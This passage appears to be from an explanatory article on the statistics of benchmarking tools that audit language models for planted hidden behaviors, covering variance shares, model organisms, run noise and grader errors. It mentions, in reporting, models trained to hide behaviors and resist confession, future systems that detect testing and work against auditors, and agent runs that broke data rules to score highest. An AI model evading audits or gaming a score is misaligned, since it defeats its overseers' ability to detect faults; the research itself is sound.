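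The natural language autoencoder also shows that the measure of skill with a tool is relative. Scores fell by 0.7 points for GPT-5.5, 0.6 for Opus and 13.9 for Gemini when they used it, an average loss of about 5.1. By the convention above, GPT-5.5 and Opus each have a skill of more than +4 with this tool, although neither gained anything from it.

Gemini did badly with the two tools that can return dozens of descriptions or hundreds of features per call, but it did no worse than GPT-5.5 when both used the oracle, which answers a question. Gemini may be less able than GPT-5.5 to ignore irrelevant material. The scores alone aren't enough to confirm this, particularly since each agent chose which positions to read.

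### Dividing up the CHIVE scores

This is a crossed design, so we can divide the spread in the table between agents, tools and their interaction, as we did with the invented table earlier. There we used averages of squared distances. With more rows and columns it is easier to use *sums of squares*, which leave out the final division by the number of scores and give the same shares.

In points, the mean of all twelve scores is 78.9, and their squared distances from it add up to 243.4.

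- **Agents.** The averages are 81.3 for GPT-5.5, 74.4 for Gemini and 81.1 for Opus, so they lie 2.3 above, 4.5 below and 2.2 above the mean. Using unrounded values, the squares of these distances add up to 30.4. Each average covers four scores, so the agents' sum of squares is 4 × 30.4 = 121.5.
- **Tools.** The averages are 80.9 for the transcript alone, 80.1 for the oracle, 75.8 for the natural language autoencoder and 78.9 for the sparse autoencoder. The squared distances from the mean add up to 15.0. Each average covers three scores, so the tools' sum of squares is 3 × 15.0 = 45.0.
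- **Interaction.** The rest is 243.4 − 121.5 − 45.0 = 76.9.

The agent therefore accounts for about 50% of the spread, the tool for 18% and the interaction for 32%. From these shares, one might conclude that the choice of agent matters far more than the choice of tool. But a single score, Gemini's 0.654 with the natural language autoencoder, contributes 183 of the 243.4. The same calculation without Gemini gives a very different picture:

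| Source | Sum of squares, three agents | Share | Sum of squares, without Gemini | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 121.5 | 50% | 0.045 | 5% |
| Tool | 45.0 | 18% | 0.605 | 71% |
| Interaction, including noise | 76.9 | 32% | 0.205 | 24% |
| Total | 243.4 | 100% | 0.855 | 100% |

The tool's share has risen from 18% to 71%, although the tools and the remaining scores have not changed. Variance shares depend on which agents are in the sample. A share that depends mostly on Gemini is of little use to someone who plans to audit with GPT-5.5 or Opus, but it matters a great deal to someone who might use any of the three.

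A factor can also explain a large share of the variance when its effect is negligible. Without Gemini, the eight remaining scores all lie between 0.808 and 0.819, and their standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.3 points, compared with 4.5 for the full table. The tool explains 71% of the variance in these eight scores, almost entirely because agents with any of the three tools averaged about 0.6 points less than agents without one. The 71% figure is correct, but a reader would probably think it means that choosing the right tool makes a big difference.

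The share attributed to interaction also includes sampling noise, because each combination of agent and tool has only one score. If Karvonen and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation, every score would probably change a little, and the sums above would count most of that change as interaction. Separating the noise from the true interaction would require repeated runs of the same combination.

Two estimates of the same uplift hint at how large the noise might be. For Opus with the natural language autoencoder at the standard settings, the uplift calculated from the table is −0.6 points, while a separate comparison of settings gives −1.2. This difference is as large as the average tool effect with Gemini excluded, so noise could easily account for the whole 24%, though not plausibly for Gemini's loss of 13.9 points.

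### Why the tools did not help

Opus's trouble, at least, does not seem to come from ignoring the tools. Each tool changed the model's yes-or-no answer on 8 to 16% of claims, usually from "this edit matters" to "it doesn't". With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions could help or mislead in individual cases. In one case, a user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot with, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must answer in natural language. From the transcript alone, Opus put the probability at 0.50. The autoencoder's descriptions contained nothing about whether a model can generate text, so Opus lowered its estimate to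 0.25. The lower estimate was more accurate, since the edit did not change Gemma's recommendation.

In another case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated function, and when CHIVE changed that default, Gemma stopped looking up xqc. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about listing famous streamers. Opus accepted fame as the explanation and lowered its probability that the edit would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, moving from the right answer to the wrong one.

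A more skilled agent might have given the descriptions less weight, but it's unclear how much it could have gained from them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the autoencoder's output explicitly named the cause of the behavior for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. On their own, these clues predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for an agent that read only the transcript. Adding the clues to that agent's predictions improved the AUROC by 0.001, so most of what the tool revealed was apparently already in the transcript. However, the judge that looked for explicit statements of cause was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed the same things as the agent.

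Attempts to get better results from the tools also failed. The researchers varied the number of calls and positions, rewrote the prompts by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool. For short transcripts, they gave Opus the autoencoder's description of every token at once, so that it no longer had to choose where to look. This should have helped if poor choices had been the main problem, but it didn't. The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B. Even so, it may be that no agent could have done much better, since some edits may have effects that nobody can predict without trying them.

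CHIVE tests only part of what an auditor does. Its agents judge a hypothesis that someone else has proposed, and they can't question the target. In AuditBench, by contrast, a vague clue about AI regulation was useful because the agent could follow it up. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that simply looking for active concepts absent from the prompt often works on fine-tuned targets. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave such traces. In CHIVE the cause is usually some feature of the prompt itself, so an agent that had learned to use activation tools this way would look in the wrong place.

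## How much depends on the target model

A target model can affect an audit score in two ways. Some hidden behaviors are hard to find with any tool. This *task difficulty* raises or lowers every tool's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. One tool can also work well on a target where another works poorly, and this *tool–task interaction* can reverse the ranking.

Petri's opposite effects on two AuditBench behaviors, mentioned earlier, show both. Each percentage below comes from 64 runs, 16 on each of four targets:

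| | Default agent | With Petri | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for animal welfare | 93.8% | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| Deferring to users | 26.6% | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| Average | 60.2% | 60.9% | 60.5% |

Dividing the variance as in the earlier tables gives 41% to the task, 59% to the interaction and almost nothing to the tool. These are extreme cases, so the shares don't describe AuditBench as a whole. Still, Petri would rank low on a benchmark with more behaviors like the first and high on one with more like the second.

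### One behavior, many recipes

Researchers often call a model with a planted behavior a model organism. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behavior affects the chance of finding it. They chose three harmless behaviors: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food whenever food comes up, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

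They planted each behavior in two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven recipes. Six train a finished model further. Two of these use transcripts and two use invented documents, as in AuditBench. The other two use direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. One recipe of each type mixes in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, repeats a stage of OLMo's original training with part of the data altered, so the model learns the behavior along with everything else in that stage.

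A target that displays its behavior more often is easier to catch. To control for this, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until all versions of a behavior appeared about equally often on relevant prompts, usually within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. AuditBench does not match its targets this way, so some of the large differences between its recipes may come from how strongly the targets show their behaviors.

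The researchers then applied four tools: an activation oracle, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens (a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers). No agent questioned the targets. For the oracle and steering, a language model read the output and guessed the behavior. For the two lenses, the score measured how much of the output was relevant to the behavior.

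Scores varied widely between recipes, and their ranking mostly changed from one behavior to the next. Integrated DPO ranked most consistently, with the lowest or second-lowest scores for the oracle and steering in essentially every comparison. The source of the training data also mattered. A second set of submarine models, trained on synthetic data, mentioned submarines as often as the first set, but the tools generally revealed less about the second set. Mixing in unrelated data, which researchers had expected to hide a behavior, had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons on OLMo, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

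Randomness in training seems to explain little of this. When the researchers trained the cake models on the same data in three different orders, the scores hardly changed. But they had the resources to run this check only on the cake models, which were already hard to interpret.

The largest drop came from distillation, in which a fresh model (the student) is trained on the answers of a model that already has the behavior. The oracle identified the behavior 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. For students of DPO-trained models, the figure was 5.6%. This may be because the original training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the first model, while the student is trained only on that model's more ordinary answers.

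These results suggest an interaction between tool and task, not only differences in difficulty. The four tools' scores are in different units, so they can't be ranked directly. But if tool and task effects simply added up, the recipes would have the same order of difficulty under every tool, and they did not. Noise could account for some of the changes in order, but it is hard to explain the activation oracle's results that way. An activation oracle can read a target's activations alone, or it can read how they differ from those of the original model. On the Italian-food models, accuracy stayed roughly constant across recipes when the oracle read activations alone but varied greatly when it read the differences, so how much better reading the differences appeared to be depended on the recipe.

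### Damaged targets

Training a model on one narrow behavior can make it worse at other tasks. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) investigated whether this damage affects what interpretability tools can find. They took 80 models from Pando, each of which recommends for or against buying a car according to a hidden rule, such as "yes if the car is from 2010 or earlier". They then retrained the original model on each rule with DPO, requiring at least 95% accuracy.

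On a test of conversational quality, the released models performed about 86% as well as the original model, and the retrained ones about 94% as well. A language model could tell the released models' written reasoning from the original's about 77% of the time, compared with 55% after retraining. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

To test the tools, Wang and colleagues gave an agent ten of a target's recommendations and a tool's output, and had it write down the rule behind the recommendations. A second model used this rule to predict 90 more. For each tool, the researchers then checked whether prediction accuracy had improved most on the targets that retraining had repaired most. They measured repair by the target's general knowledge, its conversational quality, and how natural its reasoning and activations were.

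For the logit lens, these four measures explained 25% of the variance in improvement beyond what rule complexity explained. Improvement with the lens was largest on the models that had recovered most in knowledge and conversation. For an agent that saw only the ten recommendations, the measures explained about 1%. If damage just made the rules harder to find, it should have affected this agent too, so the effect looks more like an interaction between the damage and the tool. Among the other tools, only a circuit-tracing tool showed an association that survived correction for multiple tests, and that association depended heavily on individual models.

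Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 of the Lottery models, where general knowledge and logit-lens scores had a rank correlation of 0.76. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.) These are still correlations, and retraining may have changed something else that the logit lens depends on.

Some damage to target models comes from mistakes in their training data. To look for behavior that nobody had planted, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of audits on AuditBench's first targets. In 20.3% of them, the target continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message, often a reply to what it had just said. All but 5 of these 2,240 transcripts involved targets trained with KTO. The researchers traced the fault to the KTO training data, where on average 11.2% of the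 pairs gave a user's message as the answer to imitate.

After they corrected the data and retrained these targets, the share of answers flagged for an invented user message on the worst-affected target fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. The order of the tools stayed broadly the same.

The fault could have done more harm to the comparison of tools. It came from a recipe that half the targets shared, so adding more behaviors would not have averaged it out. It could also easily have favored some tools over others, because user sampling works by making the target write a user's message.

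Checks on three of the retrained targets found smaller problems. The models kept about 95% of the original model's ability to follow instructions, but sometimes went off topic or made up facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4. An agent could mistake these side effects for the hidden behavior.

### Three biases in medical models

Wang and colleagues also built their own targets by training Llama 3.1 8B to answer multiple-choice medical questions with one of three biases. Depending on the bias, the model diagnoses rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, chooses aggressive treatment for young patients, or chooses low doses for Asian patients. They trained 603 candidates using various recipes and kept the 163 that showed their bias often enough when the patient had the relevant trait and rarely enough otherwise. Of these, 61 have the race bias, 59 the gender bias and 43 the age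 bias.

The agent, Google's Gemma 4 31B, started with ten of the target's answers. It could then question the target, for example with clinical cases of its own. A grader scored the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The agent did three runs with each tool on each target.

Without any interpretability tool, the race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. The targets' written reasoning largely explains this order. When a target with the race bias chose the biased answer, its reasoning openly relied on race 79% of the time. The figure was 44% for the gender bias and 9% for the age bias.

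The tools' effects also varied by bias. Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and a sparse autoencoder all improved the average score on the race bias, which the agent was already best at finding. But steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points on the age bias, which the agent had the most trouble finding.

Two cases show how this can happen. In the first, a target with the age bias received a case about a patient who had started taking valproic acid, and its steered answer made up a prescription for lithium. The agent suspected a bias toward prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder and did not test whether the patient's age mattered in any of its three runs. It scored 3.11 without steering and 1.00 with it. In the second, a target with the race bias chose the lowest dose for an Asian man, and the Jacobian lens returned words such as "ethnicity", "dosage" and "minimal". The agent with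 the lens identified underdosing, while the agent without it described only vague departures from good practice.

The effect of damage also varied across the three biases. Among the race targets, the Jacobian lens showed more bias-related words for those with better medical accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.49). Among the gender targets, it showed fewer bias-related words for those with better conversational quality (−0.40). Repairing a target therefore doesn't reliably make it easier or harder to read.

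The 43 targets provide a fair amount of evidence about how steering affects this age bias. The study covers only three biases, so it provides much less evidence about how steering would affect a fourth.

### Fixed and random tasks

Tasks are *fixed* if they are the only ones of interest, and *random* if they represent a larger population of tasks. A developer who wants to check models for the 14 behaviors in AuditBench can treat those behaviors as fixed. Most readers want to know whether a tool would help with behaviors outside the benchmark, so for them the behaviors are random.

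In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that language researchers often mistook results about the words they had tested for results about the whole language. Suppose an experimenter compares how quickly people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If the nouns happen to include several very common words, almost every participant will read the nouns faster. Testing more participants will make the difference look more certain, but it may exist only for these 40 words. Clark called this error the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* because it treats the chosen words as fixed rather than as a sample from the language.

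The error can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The usual tests allow for chance in the choice of participants or of words, but not both. In extreme cases, these tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should, which means at least half the time for a test with an intended rate of 5%. Judd, Westfall and Kenny later made a similar argument about the stimuli used in social psychology, as Psychological Statistics' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* discusses.

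In an audit benchmark, runs correspond to Clark's participants and behaviors to the words. AuditBench's 56 targets come from 14 behaviors with four recipes each, and targets with the same behavior tend to be easy or hard together. If the scores of two targets with the same behavior have correlation r, the 56 targets give about as much information about an average as 56 / (1 + 3r) independent ones. That is 56 targets when r = 0, about 22 when r = 0.5, and 14 when r = 1.

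The default agent's success rate of 35.5% therefore has two different standard errors. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, and an estimate usually falls within two standard errors of that value.) The rate comes from 56 × 16 = 896 runs. If the question is how the agent would do in new runs on the same targets, the usual formula gives

√(0.355 × 0.645 / 896) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

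This is slightly too cautious because the formula assumes every run has the same chance of success. Runs on very easy or very hard targets vary less than the formula predicts.

If the question is how the agent would do on new behaviors, the 14 behaviors are the sample. Suppose their average success rates have a standard deviation of 35 points (an invented figure). The standard error is then

35 / √14 ≈ 9.4 points.

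The range within two standard errors of 35.5% is about 32% to 39% for these targets, but 17% to 54% for new behaviors. Doubling the number of runs would reduce the first standard error to 1.1 points and barely affect the second. To halve the second, AuditBench would need about 56 behaviors instead of 14. This calculation assumes that its behaviors resemble a random sample of the ones that matter, but the researchers picked them by hand.

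### What pairing cancels

An uncertainty of 9 points might seem to make it hopeless to compare tools that differ by less. Fortunately, the comparison is much more precise than the individual scores, because every tool in AuditBench faces the same targets. The score of a tool on a behavior can be written as a sum:

score = overall average + tool effect + task difficulty + tool–task interaction + chance.

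Subtracting the default agent's score on the same behavior removes the overall average and the task difficulty. Hard behaviors lower both scores but don't bias the difference. If each configuration were instead tested on its own 14 behaviors, the standard error of an uplift in the invented example would be about √2 × 9.4 ≈ 13 points.

Psychologists responded to Clark in a similar way. In *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) discussed using matching or counterbalancing to control for differences between words. Matching means choosing words for each condition that are similar in relevant respects, such as how common they are. Counterbalancing means using every word in both conditions, with different participants. In seminar slides, Schuurman (2011) summarizes their view that careful use of either method greatly reduces the bias and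 makes a separate correction for words unnecessary.

For audits, this conclusion is too optimistic, because pairing doesn't remove the interaction. Petri's overall uplift in AuditBench was −4.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points if we count only chance differences between runs, so Petri seems to have hurt performance on these targets. But the uplift was +37.5 points for deferring to users and −35.9 for animal welfare. Even if the other 12 behaviors had identical uplifts, the standard deviation across all 14 would be 14.6 points, so the standard error for new behaviors is at least 14.6 / √14 ≈ 3.9 points. The average loss of 4.6 points is not much larger than that, so it's unclear whether Petri would help or hurt on average with a different set of behaviors.

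AuditBench crosses its four recipes with all 14 behaviors, so it can show how a tool's uplift depends on the recipe, as it does for the white-box tools. But researchers chose the four recipes for their contrast, not as a random sample of the ways a model might acquire a behavior, so a standard error calculated from them doesn't apply to a fifth recipe. Reporting the uplift for each recipe, as Sheshadri and colleagues do for groups of tools, is therefore more informative than relying on the average.

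### Planted and natural behaviors

Auditors want to find behaviors that nobody planted, and it isn't clear whether planted behaviors are easier or harder to find than those. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in activations, which would make tools that read activations look better than they are. The low scores on integrated and distilled models fit this view, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviors from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect. But the results with the logit lens suggest that damage from training can make a tool look worse than it is. Such damage seems common. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that many released models have less coherent preferences and have lost some of their ability to follow instructions. Because the two errors affect different tools, no single correction would fix a benchmark's scores.

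Wang and colleagues suggest making targets more like the original model. They recommend DPO and also average the weights of the trained and original models. With 80% of the weight on the trained model, one target with the age bias showed it as often as before. Moving toward the original restored much of that target's lost medical accuracy. They advise against mixing in ordinary chat data, a common remedy for traces in activations, because it made the targets' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons.

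But similarity to the original model is only a stand-in for realism, because a model that picked up a bias during ordinary training might differ from an unbiased one in many other ways. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that developers could optimize these measures for their own sake. Szablewski and colleagues instead recommend testing each tool on targets from many recipes. This doesn't require knowing which recipe is the most realistic, and a tool that works on all of them is a safer choice than one that works on a single carefully made target.

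CHIVE avoids planting behaviors by using natural ones, but this limits a benchmark to the faults of current models. In the online comment *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot, but I’m somewhat skeptical*, a reader argues that artificial targets will often be better proxies for future systems, which may detect when they are being tested and work against the auditor. Prefilling, for example, may succeed today only because current models don't check for it. If so, AuditBench's training against confession makes its targets more relevant to future audits, though also less natural.

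## Chance differences between runs, and errors in grading

An agent can audit the same target twice with the same tool and find the hidden behavior only once, mainly because language models choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero, the model should always pick the most probable word.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied chance differences between runs of coding agents. They tested three models in two scaffolds, at the usual temperature and at zero, and ran each combination ten times on each of 500 software problems, for 60,000 runs in total. Two runs on the same problem usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one case at temperature zero, both runs began with the same 93 tokens. One then wrote "Let me search" and looked inside a single file, while the other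 wrote "Let me check" and searched a whole directory. Only the second solved the problem. Temperature zero delays divergence but doesn't prevent it, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token is most probable.

Chance probably matters more when success depends on a single idea. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent tried to improve scientific machine-learning models. One large improvement required a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the agent thought of in two of four runs. Another improvement, which came mainly from using a stronger base model, appeared in every run. Audits are more like the first case, since the agent has to think of the right hypothesis.

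### Separating chance from interaction

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the success rate over n runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. For p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points with one run, 25 with four, and 12.5 with the 16 runs AuditBench uses for each tool on each target.

With only one run per combination, this noise can't be distinguished from a *three-way interaction*, in which a tool's uplift depends on the pairing of agent and task. Suppose a tool appears to help agent A but not agent B on one task, and the reverse on another. The tool may suit these pairings, or some of the runs may have been lucky. Repeated runs of the same combination can differ only by chance, so researchers can estimate the noise from these differences and subtract it from the spread between combinations. The remaining spread comes from the tools, agents, tasks and their interactions.

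Measuring a single three-way interaction takes many runs. The simplest case has two agents attempting two tasks with and without the tool, which gives eight success rates. If all are near 50% and each comes from 16 runs, the standard error of the three-way difference is √8 × 12.5 ≈ 35 points, so only a very large interaction would be distinguishable from chance. It is easier to estimate the typical size of such interactions, because many combinations contribute to the estimate.

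Rerunning the agent leaves some sources of chance fixed. In AuditBench, all 16 runs with Petri on a target drew on the same 50 conversations. If Petri happened to miss a behavior in those conversations, the miss affected all 16 runs. The formula p(1 − p)/n therefore understates the uncertainty about how well Petri would do if someone ran it again.

### How much results vary

In the coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the highest and lowest of ten scores for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even though each score was an average over 500 problems. They calculate that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the full benchmark per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. AuditBench has only 56 targets, so a single pass through them would have a standard deviation of up to 6.4 points. Its 16 passes reduce this to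 the 1.6 points calculated earlier.

An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the same coding agent in which the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

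*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent on four scientific tasks, with five runs of each. In 42% of configuration-task pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%.

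The 46.1% is an *intraclass correlation*, the expected correlation between two runs of the same configuration, and it also measures how reliable a single run is. If one run has reliability r, the average of n runs has reliability nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of five runs therefore has a reliability of 5 × 0.461 / (1 + 4 × 0.461) ≈ 0.81, which is consistent with the researchers' conclusion that about five runs are enough to compare configurations.

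Five runs are far too few when the differences are small. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons using three runs per pairing favored the weaker pairing 28 to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliable comparisons would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per pairing.

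These results are compatible with *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which attributes only 0.6 to 1.2% of the variance in language models' reasoning scores to repetition. That figure covers only differences that affect a whole repetition, such as one repetition scoring higher than another across all questions. Chance differences on individual questions fall into the unexplained remainder, which is about 25% of the variance.

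### Eight successes against one

AuditBench's best-known success for the sparse autoencoder shows how chance can affect a single comparison. On the document-trained SFT target that is skeptical of AI regulation, Sheshadri and colleagues report 8 successes in 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 in 16 without it. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 9 successes in 32 runs as given and calculates how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly. The number of ways to choose which 9 runs succeed is C(32, 9), so the probability that at least 8 of them used the autoencoder is

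[C(16, 8) × C(16, 1) + C(16, 9)] / C(32, 9) ≈ 0.0078.

Counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this to about 0.016. For a comparison chosen in advance, that would be fairly strong evidence. The lower counts mentioned earlier for the same pair, 3 successes against none, give much weaker evidence, with a p-value of 0.23. They apparently come from a different version of the results.

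But the researchers picked this case to illustrate a tool that helped, and AuditBench has 12 × 56 = 672 pairs of tool and target. If no tool had any effect, up to about 10 pairs would still show a p-value this low, about half of them in the tool's favor. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.00007. Since the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without a tool, it would need at least 13 successes in 16 with a tool to pass. The autoencoder falls short of that, but the activation oracle passes with 14 successes on this target, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion pass with 15 each.

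The autoencoder may still have helped, since the test doesn't count the relevant features it returned. But the researchers tuned the autoencoder's filter on 12 targets, including this one, so the result may be better than it would be on a new target. Another 16 runs with and without the tool would show whether the difference was luck, and testing on a new target would show whether it came from the tuning.

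### Average success and success in k runs

An auditor who can afford several runs may care less about the average success rate than about the chance that at least one run succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k for k runs. It can rank tools differently from the average. Suppose tool X always finds half of the behaviors and never finds the others, while tool Y finds every behavior in 40% of runs:

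| | Average success | At least one of 3 runs | All 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tool Y | 40% | 78% | 6% |

Such a reversal occurred in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tested language models on 45 accounting tasks, with eight runs per task. Grok 4.6 scored higher on average than GPT-6 Astra (47.2% versus 43.6%), but it succeeded at least once on fewer tasks (64% versus 76%).

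Petri may have a similar advantage in AuditBench. On the two behaviors compared earlier, the agent's average is almost the same with and without it. If the four targets with each behavior were equally hard, two default runs would find the behavior at least once 73% of the time, and two runs with Petri would do so 85% of the time. The default runs do worse because their successes are concentrated on animal welfare, where a second run adds little.

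To estimate the chance of at least one success in k runs from m runs with c successes, researchers usually calculate 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k), the fraction of all possible sets of k runs that include a success. For 8 successes in 16 runs and k = 2, this gives 77%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with the observed rate of 50% as p, gives 75%. Estimates made this way are slightly too low on average.

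Success in at least one of k runs is useful only if someone can recognize the correct answer among the k reports. A real audit has no answer key, so auditors have to check each report with further tests. If checking is difficult, the average success rate across runs is a better guide.

### Lucky guesses

AuditBench counts a run as successful if any of up to ten guesses matches, and its instructions encourage the agent to submit close to ten distinct guesses, as long as the evidence supports them. Some runs will therefore succeed without good evidence. If each uninformed guess had an independent 1% chance of matching, ten guesses would include a match about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If each had a 3% chance, they would include one about 26% of the time. The chance of an uninformed match probably varies a lot between behaviors, since an agent is more likely to guess flattery than a habit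 of defending the dignity of inanimate objects.

The easiest way to measure this is to grade existing answers against the wrong behavior, which requires no new audits. For example, the grader could compare guesses about a target that flatters users with each of the other 13 behaviors. Some matches may be legitimate because behaviors overlap. A model that flatters users may also defer to them.

A more direct test is to have the agent audit targets with no planted behavior and grade its guesses against all 14 behaviors. This also detects behaviors that the original model already had. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove these, so an agent can find a real fault that nobody planted. Ideally, the targets with no planted behavior would be trained the same way as the others, but on neutral data, so that they share any side effects of the training.

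*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) allows for models with no hidden behavior in its grading rules. The auditor may conclude that a model has none, and when that is the correct answer, any behavior it reports counts as wrong. The rules also separate exact matches from partial ones, such as a description with the right topic but the wrong trigger. AuditBench tells its agent that a hidden behavior is present, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

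Lucky guesses can also distort comparisons between tools. A tool that leads the agent to make broader or more varied guesses may raise the score without revealing anything about the target. Both checks should therefore cover the agent with each tool, as well as the default agent.

### Errors by the grader

Even without lucky guesses, the grader can make mistakes. Some automatic graders don't check the substance of an answer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-collection benchmark in which invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones, because the grader checked mainly their form. AuditBench's grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does compare the guesses with the true behavior, but it has to judge whether a loosely worded guess is close enough.

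Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and *specificity* is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the true success rate is t, the observed rate is

observed = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

The first term counts correct answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts incorrect answers that it accepts by mistake. Solving for t gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

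t = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for language models that grade answers. Suppose AuditBench's grader had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% (invented figures). The default agent's true success rate would then be (0.355 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.255 / 0.85 = 30%. The same correction applies to the other configurations:

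| Configuration | Observed | Corrected | Observed uplift | Corrected uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | 56.5% | +22.5 | +26.5 |
| Default | 35.5% | 30.0% | | |
| Petri | 30.9% | 24.6% | −4.6 | −5.4 |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | 14.5% | −13.2 | −15.5 |

Every observed uplift is 0.85 times the true one, so the benchmark understates differences between tools by 15%. The ranking stays the same as long as the grader is equally accurate for every tool. If the grader's specificity were 90% for the default agent but 80% for a tool that produces vaguer guesses, that tool would appear to add 7 points even if it were useless.

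Real graders can be less accurate than this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared a grader that detects inappropriate agreement with the majority view of three people on 299 responses. The grader flagged all 131 cases the majority had identified, but also 24 of the other 168, a specificity of 85.7%. These false positives raised the measured rate of inappropriate agreement from 44% to 52%.

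*WaXup* (2026) provides a check closer to AuditBench. A person and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each judged whether 100 self-reports in an AuditBench test described the hidden behavior, and they agreed on 89. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. But the 89% doesn't show how many errors went in each direction, so we can't get the two numbers that the correction needs from it. AuditBench's own grader is also a different model, and it judges lists of guesses.

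To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to grade a sample of answers themselves. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) recommends checking the final labels, because a process with several steps can combine mostly correct decisions into a wrong result. For AuditBench, this means judging whole lists of guesses, because one false match among ten can turn a failure into a success.

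Estimating the grader's error rates from a small sample leaves the corrected rate uncertain. If the 90% specificity came from 50 incorrect answers, its standard error would be about 4 points. This would add about 3.5 points of uncertainty to the corrected 30%, more than the 1.6 points from chance differences between runs. The uplifts are less affected because they depend only on the sum of sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data and the grader's error rates, then reporting the range of corrected results.

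*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to only slightly more than 1. The correction can also give impossible results on hard targets. With the invented error rates, the default agent's 1 success in 16 on the AI-regulation target becomes a corrected success rate of −4%. The grader would accept 10% of wrong answers on average, so a single success could easily be a grading error.

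Grading errors are a bigger problem when the measure is success in at least one of k runs. If a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers independently, an agent that never succeeds has a 41% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in five runs. Picking the best of several runs has a similar risk. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the program could use, and those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs.

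## Variance components: dividing the spread among its sources

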